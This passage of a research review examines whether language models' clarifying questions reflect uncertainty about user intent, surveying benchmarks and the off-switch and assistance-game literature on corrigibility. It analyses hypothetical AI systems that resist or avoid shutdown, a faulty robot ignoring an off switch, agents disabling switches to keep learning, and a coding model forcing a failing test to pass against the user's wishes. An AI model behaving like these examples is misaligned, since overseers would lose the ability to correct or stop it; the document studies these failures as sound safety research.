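Overall, people distinguished correct answers from flawed ones about equally well with and without the questions. Acceptance of correct answers also rose, from 61% to 76%, and the gap between acceptance of correct and flawed answers was 22 points without questions and 24 with them. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any answer. Some of this increase was reasonable, because the answers that followed matched the preferences people had just expressed, while the other group received options chosen at random. Zheng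 and colleagues point out that their design can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of receiving a more personal answer.

The researchers chose the questions in this experiment beforehand from candidates that GPT-5 generated, and the assistant asked everyone in one group two of them in every scenario, so the questions were not a sign of doubt. Even so, participants in this group rated the assistant's understanding of their needs higher than the others did (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9) and felt less need to double-check its plans.

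## Whether asking follows what is missing or how the request is worded

Researchers can learn why a model asks clarifying questions without measuring its uncertainty, by comparing how often it asks in response to two requests that differ in one respect. They can change what the model doesn't know while keeping the wording the same, or change only the wording.

### One request in four versions

Suppose an assistant can read a user's calendar, and the user writes, "Move my meeting with Priya to 3 p.m. on Thursday." The same words are ambiguous if the calendar shows two meetings with Priya and clear if it shows one. The user might also begin with "Help me with my calendar." A model could have learned to ask a clarifying question after that phrase because it often opens vague requests, but the phrase doesn't show which meeting the user means.

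The table gives invented ask rates for three models. One asks because it is uncertain which meeting the user means, one asks because of the phrase, and one asks because it is uncertain but does so more readily when the request contains the phrase.

| Opening phrase | Meetings with Priya | Uncertainty-driven | Cue-driven | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two | 80% | 10% | 60% |
| None | One | 5% | 10% | 2% |
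| "Help me with my calendar" | Two | 80% | 75% | 90% |
| "Help me with my calendar" | One | 5% | 75% | 20% |

On average, the second meeting raises the ask rate by 75 points for the uncertainty-driven model, 0 for the cue-driven model and 64 for the mixed one. The phrase raises it by 0, 65 and 24 points, respectively. A tester needs all four versions to see this. If every ambiguous request included the phrase and no clear one did, the ask rates for the two kinds of request would differ by 75, 65 and 88 points, and all three models would seem to respond to ambiguity.

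Even the full comparison can't rule out that a more specific cue prompts the model's questions, such as two calendar entries that match a name. Wording can also be informative. Someone who writes "help me with" may be happier to answer questions than someone who gives an order, so an uncertain agent could reasonably ask that person more often. But this would not justify asking many questions about the clear version, where the answers can't improve the result.

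### Pairs of clear and ambiguous tasks

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of instructions for a kitchen robot. Each pair has a clear instruction and an ambiguous one, both given with the same list of objects. In one pair, the list includes a ceramic mug and a glass mug. The clear instruction is to make coffee and pour it into "a ceramic mug", while the ambiguous one ends with "a mug".

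Taking out the word "ceramic" removes information and also shortens the instruction. The ambiguous instructions average 21.2 words and the clear ones 26.2, so a model that asked about short instructions would tend to ask about the ambiguous ones. Removing the glass mug from the list would have made the request clear without changing its wording. Poelitz and colleagues kept the instruction in their puzzle the same and changed the objects by adding look-alike pieces.

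Ivanova and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, all now several generations old. In most of the methods, a program narrowed a model's proposed actions to a set meant to include the right one with a chosen probability, and called for help if more than one action remained. The models didn't write questions. Most combinations of model and method called for help almost always or almost never. With GPT-4, the ambiguous instruction left more options than the clear one in at most 20% of pairs, and the highest figure for any model was 44%. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives lower ones.) The program linked asking to a measure of uncertainty, so the main problem was that this measure barely changed when the instruction became ambiguous.

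In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested newer models that wrote their own questions. They made an ambiguous version of each of 112 data-science tasks. In 51 tasks, they hid which column of a table the model should predict. For example, in a bike-sharing task they renamed the column "count" as "val_1", added a plausible decoy called "val_2", and asked for a prediction of "value". In the other 61, they left the data unchanged and replaced the scoring rule with a phrase such as "a standard evaluation procedure for this task". The model could ask one question before starting work.

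Under a prompt that discouraged needless questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 94% of the tasks with a hidden column and on none of the original versions. Under the same policy, most models rarely asked about a missing scoring rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on 5% of those tasks and GPT-5.4 on none. Two columns with anonymous names are an obvious sign that something is unclear, while a task without a scoring rule can look ordinary. Models that rely on visible signs of ambiguity would show this pattern. An uncertain agent might show it too, if it assumed a common scoring rule and expected little harm from being wrong. The missing rule lowered scores by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 to 0.29 for the hidden column. The two sets also use different kinds of task, so their ask rates are not a controlled comparison.

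### Facts that change a plan and facts that don't

Ask2Decide, a planning benchmark that Tang, Fan and colleagues released in November 2026, varies which missing facts matter while keeping their form the same. Its 43 tasks include planning van routes and nurses' shifts. The model receives a short request and incomplete records. An operator, either a person or a language model, knows several facts about the day that the records lack. The operator answers only questions about particular objects, so the model learns nothing by asking "Any other constraints?"

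A solver, a program that finds the best plan for a fully stated problem, determines how much each hidden fact matters. A plan's loss is 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise the loss is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to 1. For a hidden fact h, the solver looks for the plan that does least badly whether or not h is true:

Δ(h) = min over plans x of max{loss of x without h, loss of x with h}.

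If one plan is best in both cases, Δ is zero and learning h can't improve the decision. In a task about blending candy, the best profit under the day's true prices is $2,800. If the price of glucose syrup had stayed as the records list it, the best profit would have been $3,250, but the best blend would have been the same, so Δ is zero. If maltose had stayed at its old price, the best profit would have been $5,110 and the best blend would have been different, and Δ is 0.093.

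Δ also depends on what other information the model has. In a task with two vehicles, a rule that no ride may last more than 25 minutes has a Δ of zero for a model with only the records, but 0.141 for one with all the other hidden facts. An agent that weighed the value of information would therefore have to reconsider its next question after each answer.

The tasks contain 131 facts that change the best plan and 95 "twins", which are facts of the same form that don't change it. The deadlines for two vehicles, described earlier, are an example. The table shows what share of each kind the model had specifically asked about before its first plan, and what share the operator had disclosed by then. The two shares differ because operators sometimes volunteered facts.

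| Model | Relevant facts asked about (%) | Twins asked about (%) | Relevant facts disclosed (%) | Twins disclosed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39 | 27 | 52 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36 | 31 | 39 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 36 | 29 | 43 | 38 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The three models that asked regularly uncovered 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the twins. This small difference disappeared on 17 of the largest tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 24% of relevant facts and 21% of twins, and the other two asked about twins slightly more often than about relevant facts. Without the missing facts, the models' first plans were impossible to carry out on 58–98% of all tasks, compared with 5–28% when the models received every fact at the start.

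### What the small gap supports

If a model asked only because of a fact's form, it would ask about relevant facts and twins equally often, and the results are close to that. For any single model, the difference could be due to chance. For GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, the 95% interval is 42% to 63% for relevant facts disclosed and 30% to 53% for twins. The differences are in the same direction for all three models, but they come from the same tasks, so they are not independent.

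However, an agent that was uncertain about both deadlines and chose questions by information gain would also ask about them equally often. Ask2Decide is therefore a better test of whether a model takes the value of information into account than of whether uncertainty causes its questions.

Routine thoroughness might also explain why the two rates are similar, but not why both are so low. Checking every vehicle makes sense because questions have no explicit penalty within the limit of 15 operator messages, while an unworkable plan gets the maximum loss. A thorough agent would have uncovered most of the facts on small tasks, but GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of only 3.3 questions on the easiest tasks and 4.8 on harder textbook problems.

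An ideal agent might also ask about some of the twins. Suppose the best plan has vehicle 2 back at 10:20. A deadline of 10:40 changes nothing, but a model that hasn't asked doesn't know whether the deadline is 10:40 or 10:00. For most facts, the solver seems to compare only the original record with the true value, although in some tasks it allows for several possible values. Tang and colleagues suggest a baseline in which a solver chooses the questions, but they don't test one, so nobody knows how large the gap should be.

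The results are therefore weak evidence that cues cause the questions, and stronger evidence that these models are poor at judging which answers would change their plans.

The results also depend on how the operator replies. In 79 sessions with 19 people, Tang and colleagues found that 43% of human replies to a wrong plan omitted the fact that would have corrected it, compared with only 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator. The ordinary simulator therefore makes guessing look safer than it is with people. For their main tests, they used a simulator calibrated on the human sessions, which omitted the fact 48% of the time. Corrections can also make a model that asks badly look better. GLM-5.3 Flash asked only 0.6 questions per task, but its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after operators rejected its plans.

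### How hard it is to find what is missing

A model might ask about the wrong fact because finding the right one takes a lot of reasoning. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested this with problems that become solvable once the model learns one missing fact. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the task is to say how many she has left. The model chooses one option from a list: ask how many she had at first, ask how many she ate, or ask nothing. The user's goal is clear in these problems, so choosing the right question is not evidence of uncertainty about what the user wants.

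OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 reasoning model, chose correctly on 91% of school math problems written in words and 98% of those written as equations. The researchers had also removed numbers that weren't needed for the answer, which served a similar purpose to the twins in Ask2Decide. In small problems, models could identify which missing information mattered. Accuracy was much lower with long lists of options, at 50% on logic puzzles with an average of 38 options and 42% on block-stacking planning problems with 46.

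GPT-4o chose the right question on 24% of the block problems, and on only 33% of those it could solve once they were complete. A small preference for relevant facts in Ask2Decide could therefore come from limited search, even in a model that can detect that information is missing.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) extends the logic puzzles to cases with several missing facts. Models mistook fewer than 1% of the incomplete problems for complete ones, but struggled to say how many facts were missing and which ones they needed. A model that called every problem incomplete would do equally well on the first measure. Models allowed a fixed number of questions often obtained more of the required facts when they spread the questions over several turns than when they asked them all at once. This result is more informative, because a fixed list of stock questions would obtain the same facts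 either way. The models may have used earlier answers to choose later questions, or may have found it easier to choose one question at a time.

### The same need in different words

Hardly any experiments seem to reword a request without changing its meaning and then report how often models ask clarifying questions. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) and *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) vary the politeness of test questions but measure accuracy, so they can't show whether tone affects asking. Studies that make other changes to the prompt do measure asking. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) reports that reasoning models asked for information on about 25% of incomplete mathematics problems, and about 50% when the prompt told them to ask. The problems lacked the same information in both cases, so the instruction accounts for the difference. In tests by Sturgeon and colleagues, one version of Claude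 scored lower for asking when a word limit was added. Su and Cardie found that adding retrieved passages made most models ask less often, but the passages change the available information as well as the format.

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 74 computer tasks in the words of invented people, such as a retired person with little money. Nine models then carried out both versions in a web browser. On average, they met 69% of the requirements when given the original requests and 44% when given the rewritten ones. Only 24% of the models' 609 questions were about a requirement that the user had left out.

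However, the rewriting also dropped some requirements and added others, so this doesn't test wording alone. One invented user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the model sent an offer. A sensible question about that wish would count among the other 76%. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not recover the lost performance.

The best evidence on wording comes from *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (Baek, Lee and Shin, 2026), which sorted 16,447 advice requests from real conversations by style. Models asked for clarification more often in two styles that gave them little information about what the user wanted. They did so on 11.9% of vague requests that described the user's own situation and 8.1% of long messages with few specific wishes, compared with 6.7% for an average style.

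After Baek and colleagues controlled for length, topic, model and source, the odds of a clarifying question were about 2.2 times as high for the vague personal requests as for the average style. The long messages didn't differ reliably from the average. This suggests that wording matters, since the two styles were almost equally unspecific by the researchers' main measure of detail. But the users were different people with different needs. Someone who writes a long account of a problem may want a general response, which would make a question less useful. The measure of detail may also have missed information in the long messages that made the user's wishes clearer.

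An experiment could remove these differences by writing each request in both styles and having people check that the two versions can be interpreted in the same ways. By the standard sample-size formula, reliably detecting a difference between asking rates of 8% and 12% would take roughly 900 requests in each style, or fewer if responses to the paired versions are strongly correlated.

### Generic and targeted questions

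A model can ask "Could you give more context?" in response to almost any request, so the question doesn't show what information the model lacks. A targeted question, such as "Which of your two meetings with Priya should I move?", makes sense only if there are two meetings, so it is stronger evidence that the model has identified what is missing. How much stronger depends on how easily a stock question could have asked about the same missing detail.

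Suppose each request in a test lacks one of ten details, all equally often, and a model that tracks what is missing asks about the right detail 80% of the time. A model that always asks the same question is right 10% of the time, so a question about the right detail favours tracking by 8 to 1. If one detail is missing from 65% of requests, a model that always asks about that detail is right 65% of the time. The ratio then falls to 0.80 / 0.65, or about 1.2, because the missing detail is easier to predict, even though the question is just as specific.

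Software problems seem closer to the second case. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) examined annotations of 112 poorly specified problem reports and sorted the missing information into six kinds. The kind most often missing was absent from 65% of the reports, but the paper's table identifies it as error information and its text as the expected behaviour. When they removed information from complete reports, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error information was most strongly associated with success, although the ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap.

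They then trained Qwen3-8B to ask questions before the coding agent started work. At first, they taught it by imitation, and it often requested details that were already in the report or reused generic questions. They next trained it with a reward that had four equal parts:

- not asking for information already in the report;
- not repeating similar questions, within one report or across reports;
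- asking for information that the full report contained, as a sign that the user could supply it;
- asking for the kinds of information most associated with success.

They report that without the penalty for repetition, the model learns to ask reusable questions about software versions or how to reproduce the problem, which score well on almost any report. So even when a model asks for a specific, useful detail, it may be using a learned template.

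The coding agent solved 36.8% of 250 shortened reports when the model trained with the full reward asked the questions, 35.6% when GPT-5 asked them, and 22.4% with no questions. The trained model led GPT-5 by only three reports, but it asked fewer questions, an average of 3.0 compared with 5.1. It asked about error information in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. Since the reward gave the most weight to error information, this may reflect a general preference for the topic more than a judgement about each report.

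An error message describes the program rather than what the user wants. The expected behaviour is closer to the user's intent, and the trained model asked about it less often than GPT-5 did (16.7% of questions versus 21.5%). Training a model to ask for whatever best helps the task can therefore direct its questions away from what the user wants.

Questions are better evidence that a model tracks what is missing if their content changes with the missing information. On the original tasks with a clearly named column, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions were about style when the prompt encouraged asking. On the ambiguous tasks, Stoisser and colleagues found that at most 8% of any model's questions were about the wrong topic. The answers also helped Gemini 3.1 Pro predict the intended column, which it did on 55% of the ambiguous tasks when it couldn't ask and on 96% when it could.

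A conditional template might also change in this way, though a single stock question would not. For example, a model could learn to ask "Which one?" whenever two columns have similar names, and it would still ask relevant questions and use the answers correctly. Testers could check for such a rule by making the column ambiguous in an unfamiliar way, such as by giving the two candidates ordinary, dissimilar names and describing the target in words that fit both. If the model still asked which column the user meant, and stopped asking when a note in the data ruled one out, a rule about similar names could not explain its questions.

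## From doubt about a request to doubt about objectives

Even if a model asks which of two meetings to move because it is uncertain which one the user means, that uncertainty might not support the argument that doubtful machines would let people correct them. That argument depends on the machine being unsure whether what it is doing is good for the person, and a model can be unsure which meeting to move without being unsure whether moving it is good for the user.

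### The off-switch argument

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the argument its standard form. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, is known only to that person. The robot aims to do what is best for the person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

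Suppose an assistant is about to delete a folder to free up space. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to the folder being junk, in which case deleting it is worth 10, and 0.2 to the folder being important, in which case deleting it is worth −20. Deleting it at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the assistant first asks "Shall I delete this?", the person agrees only if the folder is junk, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The difference of 4 is the value of information from asking.

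In general, if π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, the gain from waiting is

E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, the gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm. But the gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and it can become a loss if the person makes mistakes. The table extends the folder example.

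| Probability that deletion helps | Person's error rate | Acting at once | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% | 4.0 | 8.0 | Wait |
| 0.99 | 0% | 9.7 | 9.9 | Wait |
| 1.00 | 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 | Tie |
| 0.80 | 10% | 4.0 | 6.8 | Wait |
| 0.99 | 10% | 9.7 | 8.9 | Act |

With an error rate of 10%, waiting stops being worthwhile once the assistant's confidence passes about 95%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows what to do and the toddler is a poor judge of that.

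### What the doubt is about

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Delete the old report," and the assistant finds two. It may be unsure which file the user means. It may also be unsure what the user prefers, such as a tidy folder or a record of earlier drafts, or what it should be pursuing, such as whether carrying out this user's requests is the right aim. The assistant can be very unsure about the file and still be certain that a completed deletion counts as success.

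*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. This AI would have good reason to ask people about colours. Its questions would come from real uncertainty about what people want, and it would use the answers correctly, but no answer could lead it to stop making paperclips.

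The mathematics of the assistance game is the same in these cases. Its hidden parameter, θ, can range over two files or over everything a person might value, and a machine can only learn about possibilities within that range. Suppose θ has two values, one for each file the user might want deleted, and the user says, "Stop, don't delete anything." Neither value explains the reply, so the assistant has to treat it as a mistake. If the mistake is equally likely under both values, the odds don't change, and deleting the file the user more likely meant still seems best to the assistant.

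Now suppose the assistant also assigns a 2% probability to the user wanting to keep both files. If a user who wanted that would say "stop" 90% of the time, and other users would say it by mistake 1% of the time, hearing "stop" raises the probability from 2% to about 65%. The assistant can defer because it had already allowed for this possibility, but it would have asked the same question about the two files if it hadn't.

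Even in REVOIR, where an explicit belief is known to cause the questions, the hypotheses are about what a user meant or prefers, not about whether REVOIR should be assisting the user at all.

### From a question to deference

To get from a clarifying question to a machine that lets people stop it, one has to accept all of these premises:

1. The model asks because it is uncertain about the user's intent.
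2. Its uncertainty extends to preferences that the request doesn't settle.
3. What it pursues is the satisfaction of those preferences, not something else that the answer happens to help with.
4. It gives some probability to being wrong about what it should pursue, including to the possibility that it should stop.
5. It treats a person's objection as good evidence on that point, better than its own judgement.

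A clarifying question about a preference can be evidence that the model is uncertain about what the user prefers. When a coding agent asks whether the user wants faster or simpler code, it may be unsure what the user values, but it could still be certain that the user wants the program finished.

Questions are much weaker evidence that the model pursues what the user prefers, because an answer can be useful for many other purposes. Asking which report to delete provides no evidence for the last two premises, since a model that accepts them and one that doesn't could be equally likely to ask. "Do you still want me to do this?" seems more relevant, but an agent may ask it because its instructions require confirmation.

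*The Veto Variable* (2026) restates the two conditions for the off-switch result. The agent's uncertainty about its objective must be well calibrated, and the agent must model the person's interventions as sufficiently rational signals of that objective. Clarifying questions alone don't show a tester that either condition holds.

### A fixed score also rewards questions

One objection is that a system trained on a fixed score will ask a question whenever the user's reply would help raise that score. Li and colleagues describe their training this way, treating the user's intent as a hidden state. A model that pursued only the score for its final answer would ask which year the user meant as readily as one that pursued the user's interests.

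But an assistance game has the same structure. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Rohin Shah and others with showing in 2020 that if the person's behaviour is fixed, finding the best assistant amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem for a single agent with hidden information. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues rely on the same reduction in REVOIR.

In the example of the two reports, suppose the model gets 1 point for deleting the right one and 0 for deleting the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for asking. One researcher can describe this as a fixed score with a hidden file, and another as a shared reward that depends on what the user knows. Every sequence of actions earns the same number of points under both descriptions, so the best policy is also the same. Even a perfect player of the assistance game asks only because the answer helps it score, so saying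 this about a model is not an objection by itself. The equivalence also means that training a model on an assistance game doesn't guarantee that the model pursues what the user wants.

Shah et al. (2020) compare assistance with reward learning, in which a system first learns a reward from people and then pursues it. Once the learning has ended, a user's remark during the task can't change the reward. An assistant in an assistance game can keep revising its estimate of the reward while it works. The two differ in how they use what people tell them, but a system with a fixed scoring rule can do the same as the assistant if the user's intent is hidden from it and it has to keep estimating that intent.

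Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained an agent together with a partner that knew the task. Information-seeking and question-answering emerged from the training. This is good evidence that questions can develop because they help two agents succeed together, but they would help just as much whether the agent was uncertain about the request or about the objective.

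### An assistant that learned from an assistance game

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant called AssistanceZero on an assistance game based on Minecraft, in which players build with blocks. Only the person could see the plan of the house, which was one of more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant could only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, so it couldn't ask questions and had to learn the goal by watching. Each correct placement or removal by either player earned 1 point, and each wrong one lost 1.

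Assistants trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, built at most about 7% of the house when working with a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that placing or breaking blocks without knowing the goal usually lost points early in training, so the assistant learned to build little or nothing. An observer might have mistaken this learned inaction for the caution of an uncertain agent.

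AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. One output of its network gives the probability of each block type at each location, and another predicts the person's next action. The assistant used both predictions to plan during training. It built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant broke others that were wrong in the same way.

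This is much better evidence of uncertainty about a person's goal than a clarifying question from an ordinary language model, because the probabilities are explicit and the planning used them. But the trained assistant did equally well when it chose actions without planning, so it no longer needed to use those probabilities at each step. The same network produces both the probabilities and the actions, so information about the goal could still have guided its actions.

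The assistant was also uncertain only about the plan of the house. If a player broke a block because they were bored with building, the assistant could treat that only as information about the plan.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried another version of PPO that rewarded the assistant only for its own correct actions. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from acting so that it could take the actions itself. Yet this assistant would be just as uncertain about the house as one with a shared reward. Uncertainty about a person's goal therefore doesn't make a machine defer unless the machine also pursues that goal on the person's behalf.

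They propose a similar game for training language models. One model would play a user with a task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. They expect this to encourage clarifying questions and reduce the reward for deception, because fooling the simulated user wouldn't fool a judge that knew the task. But the assistant would still be trained on a fixed score, and it could learn to pursue high scores instead of the user's goal. Its questions would reveal this only where the judge was wrong.

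### Where behaviour would come apart

Suppose a coding assistant's training score counted passing tests and ignored readability, and a user now wants code that colleagues can maintain. A model that pursues what the user wants has a reason to ask about style, while a model that pursues the score doesn't, because the answer can't raise its score. Not asking would still be only weak evidence that a model pursues the score, because training discouraged questions about style and either model could have learned not to ask them.

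An uncertain agent might also skip the question to spare the user. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, point out that a household robot that checked before picking up every mug would be too annoying to be useful, and that one that asks less can still stop when told to. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.)

A better check is how the model responds when the user's answer conflicts with the score. Suppose the assistant asks what to do about a failing test, and the user replies, "Leave it, it documents a bug we haven't fixed." A model that pursues passing tests gains by making the test pass anyway, while one that treats the reply as evidence about what to pursue will leave the test alone. Both would have asked the question, so only their response to the reply distinguishes them.

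The user might also say, halfway through the job, "Stop here and leave it unfinished." If unfinished work scores zero, the model scores higher by carrying on. Refusing to stop would be evidence against at least one of the premises needed for deference. Stopping is harder to interpret, because a machine can defer without being uncertain. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a framework by Nayebi that provably meets formal criteria for accepting correction and doesn't require uncertainty about preferences. Developers can also reward models for stopping when told.

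A model trained to obey should behave differently from one that defers out of uncertainty when the person is plainly mistaken. In the folder example, an error rate of 10% was enough to make a confident assistant act without waiting. An obedient model would stop for both a well-informed user and a confused one. So if a model always stops, regardless of who gives the order or what they know, obedience is the better explanation. Always stopping may well be safer, but it isn't evidence of doubt about objectives.

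### When the machine's model is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that a machine can be uncertain about what a person wants and still ignore an order to shut down. In one example, a robot can take an action worth 2 − 52θ to the person or an alternative worth 1. The person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead.

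The faulty robot has the right probabilities for θ, but it expects 2 or 54 from the action. Both are better than the alternative and shutting down, so no order changes its choice. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, and since the person can never gain more than 2, they lose on average with or without an off switch.

This robot has no reason to ask about θ, but it would have one if the alternative were worth 10. The faulty robot would then prefer the alternative when θ is 0 and the action when θ is 1. By its own calculation, asking would raise its expected result from 28 to 32. The question would come from real uncertainty about the person, but the truthful answer "1" would lead the robot to take the action and lose 50.

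A defender can reply that the robot should also have been uncertain about its formula. If it had considered a sign error possible, an order to shut down would have been evidence of one. Carey answers that the robot would then need to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Nobody can compute exactly with beliefs that broad, and the necessary approximations could contain errors of their own. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. In the original example, hard-coding the robot to obey raises the best achievable average to 0.9, although a faulty robot that could avoid the switch would still avoid it.

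The machine's model of the person can be wrong too. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, point out that most methods for learning preferences assume people choose more or less optimally, an assumption that can fail when people are still learning what they want. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent handles shutdown properly under four conditions, including that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed. A coding assistant rarely knows what its user learned in a meeting that morning. It may also have read files that the user hasn't. *The Oversight Game* reports a finding by Garber and others that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown.

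Another reply is that perfect obedience isn't the goal. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Milli and others showing that when people make mistakes, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their instructions literally. This is a good reason to want an agent that sometimes disagrees, provided it models those preferences correctly.

### When the doubt runs out

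Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a further objection, called the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that keeps learning about people will eventually learn all it can. If no uncertainty remains, it learns nothing new from a person's order to stop. If uncertainty remains that no observation could reduce, the machine can only average over the possibilities and act on the result. Either way, it behaves like a machine with a fixed objective. It may also foresee this and avoid being switched off now so that it can finish learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their model, which assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide whether to act.

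Defenders reply that if the machine allowed for people's true preferences from the start and learned about them correctly, it will end up knowing what people want, and refusing to stop would then be in people's interest. Critics answer that an off switch is needed mainly in case the learning went wrong, and the argument provides no protection in that case. This is Carey's objection again, except that the machine becomes harder to correct as it learns more. The seriousness of the problem depends partly on how soon machines become nearly certain about what people want, and they might remain usefully uncertain for a long time. A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post adds that an assistance game offers only "object-level corrigibility", meaning that people can correct the machine's beliefs about its objective but not the way it forms those beliefs.

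Uncertainty can also give a machine a reason to stay on when told to switch off. Freedman and Gleave consider a game of 100 rounds in which the robot proposes an action and the person tells it to switch off. The robot learns that this action is bad, but it has 99 rounds left to propose another. Suppose there is an even chance that the other action is worth 1 per round, and otherwise it does harm. If the robot stays on and asks, it can expect 0.5 × 99 = 49.5, compared with 0 for switching off. It therefore does nothing for the rest of the round and asks about the other action in the next. The failure is mild because the robot won't carry out the rejected action, but it has still disobeyed an order to shut down.

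The repair is to let a person who wants to hear another proposal say "wait" instead of "switch off". "Switch off" then means that no other action is worth trying, so the robot gains nothing by staying on. Until the person says "switch off", a robot with this repair can ask exactly the same questions as one without it.
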